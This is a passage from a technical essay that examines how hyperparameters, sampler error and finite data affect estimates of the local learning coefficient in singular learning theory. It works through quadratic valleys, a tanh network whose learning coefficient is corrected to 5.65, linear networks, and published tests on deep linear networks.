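The exponent of the local posterior is then −½·Σ (nβh_i + γ)·x_i². Each x_i is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/(nβh_i + γ), so direction i raises the loss by ½·h_i/(nβh_i + γ) on average. Summing and multiplying by nβ gives

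λ̂ = ½·Σ nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ).

A direction with nβh_i much larger than γ adds nearly ½, the amount each direction adds to the learning coefficient of a regular model. A direction with nβh_i much smaller than γ adds almost nothing, because the pull keeps the sampler from moving far enough to change the loss noticeably. Between these cases, a direction with curvature h_i = γ/(nβ) adds exactly ¼.

In a valley with a million directions, curvatures h_i = 1/i and γ = 1, the LLC is d/2 = 500,000 because every curvature is positive.

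| nβ | Directions with nβh_i ≥ γ | λ̂ | Share of the true LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 57 | 0.01% |
| 10³ | 1,000 | about 3,450 | 0.7% |
| 10⁴ | 10,000 | about 23,100 | 4.6% |
| 10⁶ | 1,000,000 | about 347,000 | 69% |
| 10⁹ | 1,000,000 | nearly 500,000 | nearly 100% |

When there are many flat directions, those below the threshold can contribute most of λ̂, so it can be much larger than half the number of directions above the threshold. At nβ = 10³, the thousand directions above the threshold add about 350 in total, while the 999,000 below it each add a tiny amount, which together come to about 3,100.

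If every curvature is far below the threshold, the formula simplifies to λ̂ ≈ (nβ/2γ)·Σh_i, which is proportional to the sum of the curvatures, an older measure of how sharp a minimum is. Lau and colleagues note that their estimator resembles such measures, but argue that it differs because the local posterior of a singular model is not Gaussian. That difference disappears if the pull is strong enough to make the posterior nearly Gaussian.

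The pull also shrinks the estimate for the degenerate directions that singular learning theory was built to describe. For K = w⁴, whose learning coefficient is ¼, the estimate is about 0.22 with nβ = 10 and γ = 1. With γ = 300 it drops to 0.0003, because the pull keeps w so close to zero that w⁴ is negligible. An ordinary direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.016 at the same settings, so the estimator still ranks the flatter direction as simpler, but neither estimate is close to the direction's learning coefficient.

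The pull also makes the estimate depend on the choice of coordinates, although the LLC itself does not. If we rescale a weight to make its value α times larger, its curvature becomes α² times smaller and may fall below the threshold for the same γ. Lau and colleagues tested this on small ReLU networks, where one can scale one layer up and the next one down without changing the outputs. The estimate stayed the same, up to sampling error, as the scale factor varied over eight orders of magnitude. However, they had set the preconditioner by hand, using the known scale factor.

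### The training-set size drops out

The number of tokens the network was trained on does not appear in the update rule or the estimate. Both n and β appear only in the product nβ, which the researcher chooses. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) lists the sample size n as a hyperparameter, alongside β and γ. The training set affects which w* the network reached, and the estimation data affect how precisely we know L, but neither determines nβ, the weight on the loss.

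*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) reports using nβ = 10 and γ = 300 for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Watanabe recommends β = 1/log n for n samples, which gives nβ = n/log n, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ for the model's roughly 300 billion training tokens. Counting sequences of 2,000 tokens as the samples changes only the logarithm, which raises the weight on the loss per token to 1.6 × 10¹⁰. Both values are about a billion times larger than the nβ = 10 used.

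We can interpret the local posterior at nβ = 10 as that of a Bayesian learner that starts with a Gaussian prior centred on w*, with a standard deviation of 0.058 for each weight, and then sees ten tokens of exactly average difficulty. Pythia-6.9B was trained on about 43 tokens per parameter, but the measurement uses the equivalent of one token per 690 million parameters.

The objection that language models have too few tokens per parameter therefore concerns the wrong quantity. It would apply to a description of the Bayesian posterior after training. Training longer to raise n/d from 43 to 4,300 would leave nβ at 10 unless the researcher changed it. But the sampler is much further from the limit in which λ is defined than the ratio of 43 suggests.

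The threshold γ/nβ varies widely between published experiments:

| Network | Parameters | nβ | γ | Threshold curvature γ/nβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks (Lau and colleagues) | 100,000 to 100 million | 72,000 | 1 | 0.000014 |
| Image classifier for MNIST (Lau and colleagues) | 1.9 million | 5,450 | 100 | 0.018 |
| Two-layer transformer (Lau and colleagues) | 3.4 million | 22 | 100 | 4.6 |
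| Pythia-6.9B (Chen and Murfet) | 6.9 billion | 10 | 300 | 30 |

The first two values of nβ follow from β = 1/log n and the size of the data set. For the third row, Lau and colleagues give β = 1/log 100 with a batch size of 100, so I take n to be 100.

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the first network uses squared error and the others use a classification loss. Even so, researchers have checked the estimator against known coefficients at thresholds about two million times lower than the threshold for Pythia-6.9B.

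The transformer in the third row was trained on about 5 billion tokens, or 1,500 per parameter. It is far safer than Pythia-6.9B by the tokens-per-parameter standard, yet its nβ is almost as small.

Dividing λ̂ by nβ gives the average rise in loss from w* to the sampled networks. At nβ = 10, an estimate of 20 means a rise of 2 nats per token. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, roughly the size of Pythia's vocabulary, gives a loss of 10.8 nats. If the loss at w* is 2 nats, an estimate above 88 at the same nβ would mean that the sampled networks do worse on average than uniform guessing.

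### Why practitioners do not use β = 1/log n

Watanabe chose his temperature to estimate the free energy. At inverse temperature β, the posterior average of the total loss is n·L_n(w₀) + λ/β to leading order, which matches the leading terms of the free energy when β = 1/log n. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (Takio and Suzuki, 2025) restates his more precise result that exactly one β between 0 and 1 makes the posterior average equal to the free energy. That β is 1/log n plus a smaller term that depends on the model, the prior and the true distribution.

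Estimating λ alone allows more freedom in choosing the temperature. Watanabe's theorem covers β = β₀/log n for any positive constant β₀, and Chen and Murfet cite it to justify other temperatures. But β₀ has to stay constant as n grows, so nβ must go to infinity, and holding nβ at 10 does not satisfy that condition. For a single data set, one can always write β as β₀/log n, which for Pythia-6.9B gives β₀ of about 10⁻⁹. Watanabe's rule itself gives nβ = 10 for a data set of 36 samples.

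The theorem's guarantee would be weak even at the recommended temperature. According to Takio and Suzuki, the error of such estimators shrinks only as 1/√(log n). Going from a thousand samples to 300 billion would roughly halve it. They also write that a related method of Watanabe's, which compares two temperatures, has no established criterion for choosing them and that its results are highly sensitive to the choice.

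Practitioners depart from the rule because SGLD works better at other temperatures, as Chen and Murfet report. The quadratic valley shows why. In a direction with precision p = nβh + γ, each update multiplies x by (1 − εp/2) and adds noise, so the sampler diverges unless εp is below 4. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size, and the number of steps needed in the flattest directions is proportional to the ratio of the largest precision to the smallest. If the curvatures h run from 0 to 150 and γ = 300, this ratio is 6 when nβ = 10 and more than five billion when nβ = 1.1 × 10¹⁰.

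The value 150 is the largest curvature an earlier study found in a trained image network with 270,000 parameters. Chen and Murfet cite it because they found no measurements for large transformers.

### Temperature as a resolution dial

To interpret estimates made at such settings, Chen and Murfet treat the distribution of text as a large matrix that links contexts to continuations. They split this matrix into modes, which are patterns ordered by strength. For a simple two-token pattern, the strength is the square root of the pair's probability, so a pair that makes up one millionth of the text has strength 0.001. Dropping every mode below a cutoff strength gives a coarser distribution, which they call the effective true distribution.

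Their main theorem compares two SGLD runs that start at the same w* and use the same noise. One run takes its gradients from the real text and the other from the coarser version. Suppose that, everywhere the sampler goes, swapping one distribution for the other changes the gradient by less than A and the loss by less than B. With a constant step size, the two estimates then differ, with high probability, by less than about

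nβ·Q·A/(γ/nβ − M) + 2nβ·B,

where Q bounds the gradient of the loss and M bounds how fast the gradient can change. For their Pythia settings, with Q = 10 and M = 20, the bound is 10A + 20B. If A is 0.05 and B is 0.025, the estimates differ by less than 1, and the estimator cannot usefully tell the real text from the coarser version.

If we increase nβ, A and B must shrink to keep the bound the same, which means restoring some of the weaker modes. Chen and Murfet conclude that the inverse temperature works as a "resolution dial". At low nβ, the estimate reflects the loss on common patterns, and at higher nβ it also reflects rarer ones. This fits the quadratic formula, in which a higher nβ lowers the threshold curvature, so flatter directions also contribute.

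The theorem requires nβ·M to be smaller than γ, which at the Pythia settings means M must be below 30. They cannot say whether large transformers meet this condition. They suggest halving nβ and doubling γ, which would raise the limit on M to 120, but concede that the condition would be unrealistic if M were orders of magnitude larger. The proof also requires large batches, while SGLD relies on small ones.

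The condition nβ·M < γ also limits the theorem to the regime where the pull is stronger than the loss in every direction, because M bounds every curvature and so nβh_i < γ for every i. In a quadratic valley, each direction then adds less than ¼ to the estimate, which stays below d/4, half the LLC. In this regime λ̂ is close to a weighted sum of curvatures, and its link to the volume exponent is weakest.

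Changing nβ can reverse which of two networks has the higher estimate. Suppose one network has 100 directions of curvature 1 and another has 10,000 directions of curvature 0.001, with all other directions exactly flat and γ = 1. At nβ = 1, the estimates are 25 and 5. At nβ = 1,000, they are 50 and 2,500. Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that estimates in transformers are accurate, but they believe the order is correct, so that an attention head with a higher estimate than another also has a higher true coefficient. The example shows that the order can be wrong. Whether real networks differ in this way is an empirical question. When Chen and Murfet wrote, researchers had hardly studied how β affects estimates for transformers, beyond choosing a workable value.

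### Checkpoints that are not minima

The LLC requires w* to be a local minimum of the population loss. Wang and colleagues note that there is no clear way to verify this condition, and that it is unlikely to hold for the mid-training checkpoints they study.

Adding a slope to the quadratic valley shows the effect. If direction i has slope g_i, the centre of the local posterior moves downhill, and the estimate loses

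Σ (nβg_i)²/p_i · (1 − nβh_i/2p_i), with p_i = nβh_i + γ.

In a steeply curved direction, where nβh_i is much larger than γ, the estimate falls by approximately nβ times the amount by which the checkpoint's loss exceeds the loss at the bottom. If a checkpoint is 0.01 nats above the bottom, the estimate falls by 0.1 at nβ = 10. At nβ = 1.1 × 10¹⁰, it falls by about a hundred million and probably becomes negative. A low nβ therefore makes it possible to get sensible estimates from unfinished checkpoints, but it gives only a coarse view of the loss.

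Negative curvature causes a similar problem. In a direction with negative curvature h, the local posterior exists only if nβ|h| is smaller than γ, and the direction then contributes negatively to the estimate. A large γ keeps the sampler from moving far away, which may be why the settings for transformers use values of 100 and 300.

Negative estimates occur in practice. Lau and colleagues attribute them to a w* that is not near a minimum, or to a sampler that moves into a region of lower loss. They list smaller steps, shorter runs and a larger γ as remedies, but the first two may leave the neighbourhood unexplored, and the third may outweigh the loss. For difficult cases they recommend a γ between 1 and 10, well below the values used for transformers. In their experiments with the image network ResNet18, they removed negative and diverging estimates by hand, and report that these were too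 rare to change the curves.

It is surprising that the method works at all on such checkpoints. An earlier paper on transformers suggested that the estimator effectively measures a different loss, one with a critical point at the current parameters. Chen and Murfet think the loss on the effective distribution is a plausible candidate, since a network could be at a minimum for the patterns it has already learned while still improving on the others. They say they have not fully resolved this.

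### Errors from the sampler

Even with a suitable nβ and γ, SGLD only approximates the average it is meant to compute. For a quadratic direction with precision p, the update rule gives an exact long-run variance of 1/(p·(1 − εp/4)) instead of 1/p. With εp = 1, the variance is a third too large, and so is that direction's contribution to λ̂. Physicists who simulate fields on a lattice have long known of this kind of error, and Chen and Murfet suggest borrowing their corrections.

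Steps that are too small produce the opposite error, because the sampler stops before it has spread out. Chen and Murfet give step sizes of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ for Pythia-6.9B, with runs of 100 steps. Under the plain update rule with γ = 300, the variance in a nearly flat direction would reach 95% of its long-run value with the larger step size and 26% with the smaller one. Preconditioning changes the effective step sizes, so these figures may not describe the actual runs, but they show that an estimate can depend on settings that do not appear in the theory.

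Lau and colleagues recommend running the sampler until the recorded loss is flat, since even a slow upward drift can mean that the estimate is much too low. In their experiments on ResNet18 and deep linear networks, they discarded the first 90% of each run. To choose the step size, they borrow the acceptance test from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which rejects steps with large numerical errors. They use the acceptance rate only as a warning sign and aim for 0.9 to 0.95. The step size should be reduced if the rate is below this range and can be increased if it is above, although their appendix reverses these two corrections.

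They also compared SGLD with MALA on a network with two hidden layers of twenty units, using data sets of 100 to 100,000 samples. The estimates agreed at every data set size, and SGLD needed much less computation on the larger ones. This supports using small batches, but the network had fewer than a thousand parameters, and agreement between two samplers does not show whether nβ is large enough.

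This work includes no such comparison with a more exact sampler for large language models. Urdshals and colleagues, whose estimates cover Pythia models up to 6.9 billion parameters, say the main limitations of their approach are its sensitivity to hyperparameters and the likely gap between estimated and true values.

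## Exactly solvable networks compared with the asymptotic value

For a few simple models, we can calculate how λ̂ changes with n and compare it with the learning coefficient without using a sampler. Vaintrob's argument against interpreting λ̂ as a description of the geometry of a singularity rests on three such models. He initially used the wrong coefficient in the most detailed one, and the corrected example is weaker but still supports his argument.

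### A tanh network that learns zero

In *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob takes a network with one input x, 128 hidden units and one output:

f(x) = a₁·tanh(b₁x) + a₂·tanh(b₂x) + … + a₁₂₈·tanh(b₁₂₈x).

The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The network has 256 parameters, the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the correct output is always zero. Up to a constant factor, the excess loss is the average of f(x)². Vaintrob chose this example to favour singular learning theory, because the singularity is exact and mathematicians know its coefficient.

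He expands f in Hermite polynomials, one for each degree k. The first odd ones are x and (x³ − 3x)/√6. When x is standard normal, the average product of two different Hermite polynomials is zero and the average square of each is one. If f is the sum of c_k times the k-th polynomial, the average of f² is therefore the sum of the c_k². Each term in the expansion of f is called a mode. The even modes vanish because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x).

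The squared coefficients shrink roughly as e^(−π√k). The π appears because the nearest point to the real line where tanh becomes infinite is iπ/2, at a distance of π/2, and squaring the coefficients doubles this. Vaintrob found that the coefficients followed the predicted curve in random networks with input weights between −1 and 1. He computed the averages with a quadrature formula, because random sampling at that accuracy would take more data than the largest existing models train on.

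Since n samples resolve loss differences only down to about 1/n, a mode of squared size c² has almost no effect until n reaches 1/c², or about e^(π√k). Each mode that does matter holds one combination of weights near zero, which adds at most about ½ to λ̂. Counting odd modes then gives a ceiling on λ̂:

| Mode k | Samples needed, e^(π√k) | Odd modes up to k | Ceiling on λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 1 | 0.5 |
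| 9 | 12,000 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 25 | 6.6 million | 13 | 6.5 |
| 49 | 3.6 billion | 25 | 12.5 |
| 99 | 38 trillion | 50 | 25 |
| 255 | 6 × 10²¹ | 128 | 64 |

These thresholds omit constant factors. Summing over 128 units increases the coefficients, and input weights below 1 decrease them, so a threshold could easily be off by a factor of 100.

The ceiling on λ̂ grows as (log n)²/4π², which is 4.8 at a million samples and 19 at a trillion. Vaintrob conjectures, but can't prove, that λ̂ also grows as (log n)², up to a constant factor. The free energy would then grow as (log n)³, instead of in proportion to log n as in the theorem, because λ̂ is the rate at which the free energy rises with log n. If λ̂ equalled its ceiling, the complexity penalty at a million samples would be about 22 nats.

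He tested the conjecture by sampling the local posterior at a range of temperatures. The estimates grew quadratically in the logarithm, as he had predicted. He warns that sampling at low temperatures is notoriously finicky and that the measurement may be flawed.

### The coefficient is about 5.65

The post gives the learning coefficient of this network as 64. If every output weight a is zero, the output is zero whatever the 128 input weights are. That leaves 128 directions in which the loss can rise, and each adds at most ½, so λ is at most 64. Vaintrob took this upper bound to be the exact value.

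Gerraty, a PhD candidate at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory, objected in the comments that the true value is much lower. Vaintrob agreed, saying that he had misremembered the coefficient as half the width and that Watanabe had emailed him the same correction. He said he planned to update the post, but maintained that the fundamental issue was unchanged.

The exact value had been in the literature for years. The power series of tanh is

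tanh(bx) = bx − (bx)³/3 + 2(bx)⁵/15 − …,

so the coefficient of x^m in f(x) is a constant times the sum of a_i·b_i^m over the hidden units. The network computes zero exactly when this sum vanishes for every odd m. Mathematicians call singularities of this kind Vandermonde type, after a matrix whose rows list the successive powers of a number. Aoyagi (2008), in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, proved a formula for the one-input case. For H hidden units, one output and a target of zero, it reduces to

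λ = (k(k + 1) + H)/(2(2k + 1)), where k is the largest whole number with k² ≤ H.

For H = 128, k is 11 and λ = 260/46, or about 5.65.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) explains such formulas as buying items on a budget. The budget is the number of input weights, here 128, and each power x^m in the series is an item with price m. One buys the cheapest items first until the budget runs out, and may buy a fraction of the last one. λ is half the number of items bought. The powers here are odd, so the first eleven items cost 1 + 3 + … + 21 = 121, and the remaining 7 buys 7/23 of the next. That makes about 11.3 items, so λ ≈ 5.65.

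The rule makes sense in terms of volume. Suppose the tolerance is ε and every input weight is smaller than some t. This restriction multiplies the volume by t¹²⁸, a large reduction, but it also makes the coefficient of x^m no larger than about t^m, so high powers fall within the tolerance without further restrictions on the weights. The best compromise is t = ε^(1/46), at which x²³ is only just within the tolerance.

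Aoyagi's theorem also covers the other perfect solutions. Where the output weights are zero and the input weights are all nonzero and different in size, the local coefficient is 64. The much lower value of 5.65 occurs at the origin, where all the weights are zero. It is also the coefficient of the whole model, which equals the smallest local coefficient. A regular model with 256 parameters would have a coefficient of 128.

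The coefficient depends strongly on the activation function. The table gives values for the same network with other functions in place of tanh:

| Activation function | Powers in its series | λ at width 128 |
|---|---|---|
| identity (a linear network) | 1 | 0.5 |
| tanh | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 5.65 |
| swish, also called SiLU | 1, 2, 4, 6, … | at most 5.89 |
| e^x − 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 7.75 |

The learning coefficient also depends on the number of inputs. For a tanh network with 128 hidden units and a target of zero, Kurumadani's formula gives upper bounds of 18 for two inputs, 35 for three, and 64 for five or more. The true values may be lower. In a linear network with equal numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs, the same kind of bound is a third above the true value.

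Aoyagi and Kurumadani both assume bounded inputs, but Vaintrob's are normally distributed, so strictly speaking the theorem does not cover his network. The difference should not affect the exponent, which depends on only the first dozen odd powers.

### Where the plateau would begin

λ̂ must eventually level off at 5.65 instead of 64. The ceiling on λ̂ reaches 64 at about 6 × 10²¹ samples, but it reaches 5.65 at about two million. The argument that rules out the plateau below 10²¹ samples therefore fails, and the same argument now rules it out only below a few million. For 256 parameters, two million is still nearly 8,000 samples per parameter.

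Aoyagi's coefficient grows as half the square root of the width, whereas Vaintrob's original value was half the width itself. The corrected threshold therefore grows much more slowly:

| Width | Parameters | λ (Aoyagi) | Earliest plateau | λ as first posted | Earliest plateau as first posted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | 2 | 4,000 | 8 | 40 million |
| 128 | 256 | 5.65 | 2 million | 64 | 6 × 10²¹ |
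| 1,024 | 2,048 | 16 | 70 billion | 512 | 5 × 10⁶¹ |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 50 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 5,000 | 10¹⁹³ |

With the correction, the logarithm of the threshold grows as the fourth root of the width instead of the square root, so the threshold still grows faster than any power of the width. A tanh network with 20,000 parameters would need at least 10¹⁵ samples per parameter, so the example still supports Vaintrob's claim that the limit can be out of reach at ordinary sizes.

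These thresholds are also only lower limits, because counting modes shows that λ̂ cannot reach 5.65 earlier, but not that it stays there afterwards. The value 5.65 comes from settings in which the input weights have shrunk to about ε^(1/46), which is 0.55 at a tolerance of 10⁻¹² (a trillion samples) and falls to 0.1 only at 10⁻⁴⁶. The power series of tanh(bx) converges only where |bx| is below π/2. With b = 0.55, inputs must be within about 2.9 of zero, and the 0.4% of normal inputs outside this range are far too many to neglect at a tolerance of 10⁻¹². By this rough estimate, the network is not yet in its singular regime at a trillion samples. Until it is, λ̂ could rise above 5.65 and come back down, since the ceiling at a trillion samples is 19.

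The corrected coefficient, λ = 5.65, makes the theory look better as a rough guide. At a million samples the ceiling on λ̂ is 4.8, close to 5.65 and far from the 128 of a regular model. But the agreement is partly luck, because λ̂ is still climbing. The leading term λ·log n is about 78 nats, more than three times the 22 nats that the mode count allows.

Vaintrob objects that at realistic n the volume of good settings also depends on many finite widths, and that these outweigh the singular structure. He does not conclude that classical curvature would do better. Every second derivative of the loss is zero at the origin, and he writes that any meaningful theory has to take the singularity into account.

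### Linear networks, where small samples are enough

Vaintrob also claims that the choice of activation function affects only the details of the exponential growth. Gerraty accepts the argument for tanh but disputes the general claim, because the argument needs λ to grow with the width. He says λ can stay constant in a two-layer linear network however wide it is, and that the same holds after a softmax function (which turns a list of numbers into probabilities) and, under some conditions, for ReLU networks. He cites Aoyagi's *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025), which sets out to find the coefficients of deep linear networks and of ReLU networks with one hidden layer. With a constant λ, the lower limit on the data no longer grows with the width. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks and added that activation functions with few powers in their series have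 similarly low coefficients.

A linear network can get close to its asymptotic value at very small n. If we replace tanh by the identity in Vaintrob's network and give every weight a standard normal prior, the output is z·x, where z is the sum of the 128 products a_i·b_i. Under the prior, z is nearly normal with variance 128, so λ̂ at n samples is about ½·128n/(1 + 128n). At n = 1, this is within 1% of the true coefficient of ½.

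The researcher who defended the theory on LessWrong said that it often works without enormous samples, and a slightly larger linear network supports this. The network has 10 inputs, 100 linear hidden units and 10 outputs, so d = 2,000 parameters, again with standard normal priors, a target of zero and noise of variance 1. Aoyagi's formula for this class of networks gives λ = 10·10/2 = 50 at any width of 20 or more. With n = 200 samples, the asymptotic prediction error λ/n is 0.25 nats.

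The data depend on the weights only through the 10-by-10 product of the two weight matrices. The prior on this product is so broad that Bayesian learning amounts to ordinary linear regression with a flat prior. The exact expected error is about 0.256 nats, so the formula is within 3% with one sample for every ten parameters. The classical formula d/2n gives 5 nats.

The linear network has only 100 independent modes, all of similar strength, so a small sample is enough to determine them all. The tanh network has an infinite series of ever weaker modes, and each tenfold increase in data makes a few more detectable. Vaintrob accepts cases like the linear network, and lists two settings where it makes sense to interpret λ̂ geometrically: highly symmetric tasks on linear and shallow quadratic models, and models with roughly 20 parameters.

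*Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities* (Watanabe and Amari, 2003) studies a true distribution that lies off the singular set, at a distance that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the two can never be clearly distinguished from the data. If each hidden unit has more than three input weights, the Bayesian prediction error is smaller than that of the corresponding regular model, whatever the true distribution. With three or fewer, the error is larger for some true distributions. A singularity can therefore affect learning even when the true distribution is only near it, although this analysis requires the true distribution to move closer as n grows, which a real data source does not do.

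### A matrix whose singular values follow a power law

Vaintrob's second case is a linear network that does have a long tail of weak patterns. It learns two matrices whose product should match a fixed target matrix. Engineers do something similar when they replace a large weight matrix with a product of two thin ones to save memory or computation.

A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. By symmetry, the Bayesian answer depends on the target matrix only through its singular values. Singular learning theory makes a nontrivial prediction when some of these values are exactly zero, and the prediction is accurate once n is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero value.

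Vaintrob notes that in the weight matrices of real networks, the i-th singular value is roughly i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. None of these values is zero. To apply the theory anyway, one would choose a cut-off and treat values below it as zero and values above it as large.

With α = 0.5, the i-th value becomes visible when n is about i times the sample size that reveals the first one. Take a target with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and a product of matrices of width 100. Aoyagi's formula gives a coefficient for each choice of cut-off r:

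| Values kept, r | λ if the rest were zero | Relative n that reveals value r | Relative n that reveals value r + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53,488 | 10 | 11 |
| 50 | 72,188 | 50 | 51 |
| 100 | 95,000 | 100 | beyond the network's width |

The cut-off at 50 would be justified only if the relative n were much larger than 50 and much smaller than 51, which is impossible. The coefficient also nearly doubles between the cut-offs at 10 and 100, while n grows only tenfold. An estimate of λ at one n would mostly reflect how far down the list the cut-off falls at that n.

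Vaintrob says that the singular prediction gets even the scaling with n wrong here, but he omits the calculation. He also offers two possible defenses of the theory. The important part of a real matrix might be the part that does not follow a power law, or factorizing one frozen layer might be a poor model of how a whole network learns. The table relies only on the power law, so the first objection also applies to it.

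### Modular addition and the distribution over neurons

The third case is a network trained with squared error on modular addition, which is adding numbers on a clock face. Such networks often memorize their training examples first and generalize only much later, a pattern called grokking. Vaintrob cites a mean-field analysis of Bayesian learning on this task that agrees with experiment. In that analysis, each neuron in effect draws its row of weights at random from one fixed distribution. With many neurons, the random errors average out and the network's output is close to the right answer.

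To leading order, the free energy is then a fixed amount per neuron, and the distribution over weights determines that amount. This amount is a numerical integral and generally not rational, whereas a learning coefficient is always rational. Vaintrob says that in a certain idealization this description of the free energy holds until n is exponentially large in the number of neurons.

A toy model shows how such a term arises. Suppose N neurons each have one weight with a standard normal prior, the network outputs the average of the squared weights, and the correct output is 2. A typical draw from the prior gives an output near 1. For the output to be 2, the weights must look like draws from a normal distribution with variance 2, and the probability of this falls as e^(−0.153N).

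The parameter settings that minimize the loss form a sphere, so the loss rises in a single direction and the learning coefficient λ is ½. With N = 1,000 and a million samples, the complexity penalty is about 158 nats, of which λ·log n contributes only 6.9. The λ·log n term would equal the rest of the penalty only at about 10¹³² samples.

In this model λ̂ is close to ½ at ordinary sample sizes, so the estimator gives the right coefficient, but it doesn't show which solution is more probable under the posterior. If a second solution had the same coefficient but a penalty of 0.163 nats per neuron instead of 0.153, the two values of λ̂ would be equal, yet the first solution would be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable.

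Mean-field theory is an approximation, as Vaintrob says, and it needs correction terms when the network has few neurons compared with the size of the clock. He also reports that in modular addition λ̂ tracks the description length of the algorithm a network has learned, whether the network generalizes or memorizes.

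## Tests of the estimator against known coefficients

Exact calculations don't test the sampler. Testing the whole procedure requires networks that are large enough to be hard for SGLD to sample and simple enough that their learning coefficient has been derived. Deep linear networks are the largest such class. They multiply the input by a product of weight matrices, and they are highly singular because many different sets of matrices give the same product. Aoyagi published a formula for their learning coefficient in 2024.

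### Deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters

Lau and colleagues generated 545 such networks in six size classes. For each network they drew the number of hidden layers and the width of every layer at random, then filled the matrices with standard normal numbers. With probability one half, they replaced a matrix with one of random lower rank. They drew the inputs uniformly between −10 and 10 and used the network to compute the outputs, without added noise. They started SGLD from the true weights, with γ = 1 and batches of 500 samples.

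The table gives their settings and two ratios computed from them. The last column divides n by the largest input width in the class.

| Parameters d | Largest width | Samples n | SGLD steps | Networks | n/d | n per input (lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 1 million | 50,000 | 100 | 10 | 2,000 |
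| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 million | 50,000 | 99 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 2,000 | 1 million | 50,000 | 93 | 0.1 | 500 |
| 100 million | 3,000 | 1 million | 50,000 | 54 | 0.01 | 333 |

The largest networks had one sample per hundred parameters, a far lower ratio than that of any published language model in the earlier table. Lau and colleagues report that the estimates remain accurate up to 100 million parameters, and they mention no loss of accuracy where samples were scarce. They show the errors only as plots, and their main plot has logarithmic axes, on which an error of 10% is hard to see. Estimates made at weights found by gradient descent were about as good as those made at the true weights.

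Larger networks were harder to sample. The two largest classes needed steps 25 times smaller than the smallest class did. The experimenters tuned the sampler for each class rather than for each network, and some chains diverged. Some runs also had low acceptance rates, which the experimenters use to detect numerical errors, and they warn that estimates from those runs may be poor. The largest class has only 54 networks, partly because chains diverged and partly because of the computing budget.

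Furman and Lau present these experiments as a test in their own right, since earlier work had recovered known coefficients only in two-dimensional toy models. They conclude that a properly tuned estimator is reliable for deep linear networks. They say its reliability for nonlinear networks can't be settled until mathematicians derive more of the true coefficients.

### Why so few samples per parameter were enough

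These results refute the simplest form of the objection, that an estimate must be wrong if a model has more parameters than data. But the networks were easier test cases than the ratio n/d suggests.

The data constrain only the product of the matrices. Each sample gives one equation for each row of that product, so the number of equations per unknown entry is n divided by the input width, which is at least 333 in every class. By that count, every network had enough data. Nobody knows of a similarly small set of unknowns that the data constrain in a language model.

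The lack of noise also made the estimates more accurate. In a regular model scored at its true parameters, noise of the size the model assumes lowers the estimate by a fraction β on average, because the true parameters no longer fit the sample best. With β = 1/log n and a million samples, that would be 7%. Without noise, the true weights fit every sample perfectly, so this error disappears.

Most directions in these tests were also either exactly flat or steep enough to count fully, although products of random matrices have some weak directions. Inputs between −10 and 10 have a variance of 33, so a single linear layer trained on mean squared error has a curvature of 67 in every direction. The pull, through γ/nβ, and the length of the run both limit how flat a direction the sampler can resolve. In the largest class, the run length matters more, and a direction reaches half its full contribution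 at a curvature of about 0.01, thousands of times below 67. A language model may have many directions between flat and steep.

The pull had little effect, and the sampler stayed local because the run was short. Over 50,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸, the noise moves a weight in a flat direction by about 0.03, whereas a pull of γ = 1 would let it wander to about 1. These experiments therefore did not test the regime of the Pythia settings, in which the pull may outweigh the loss in most directions.

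### Five samplers at points with different degeneracy

The reference coefficients could also be too low. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all perfect solutions, but Lau and colleagues measured at randomly generated ones, where the local coefficient can be higher. For two square layers of width 100, one invertible and one of rank 50, the formula gives 4,688, while the local coefficient at those weights is 5,000. With ten layers, one of which has rank 50, the gap grows to 13%. An exact estimator would therefore appear to be wrong at such weights.

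*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) removed this ambiguity by using square networks with noisy data and two kinds of perfect solution. At "special" points, every layer has the same low rank and the coefficient is the lowest possible, so Aoyagi's formula is exact. At "generic" points, the layers have different ranks, and finding the coefficient requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which is infeasible for large networks. The networks with generic points therefore have at most about 10,000 parameters, while those with special points have up to about 100 million.

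One study compared plain SGLD with four other samplers. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD adapt the step size of each weight to its recent gradients, while SGHMC and SGNHT add a form of momentum.

| | SGLD | RMSPropSGLD | AdamSGLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special points | consistently too low | accurate over a wide range of step sizes | accurate over a wide range of step sizes |
| Generic points | accurate | too high | too high |
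| When steps are too large | many chains diverge, but some give plausible wrong values | estimates far above d/2, with spikes in the loss | gradual decline with no obvious sign |

Every sampler reached an average error of zero at some step size. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because steps that are too small give low estimates and steps that are too large give high ones, so the error has to cross zero somewhere. Finding that crossing requires knowing the true coefficient, which we don't for a language model. A sampler that works over a wide range of step sizes, or that fails visibly, is therefore more useful there than one with a perfect score at its best setting. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSPropSGLD for these reasons.

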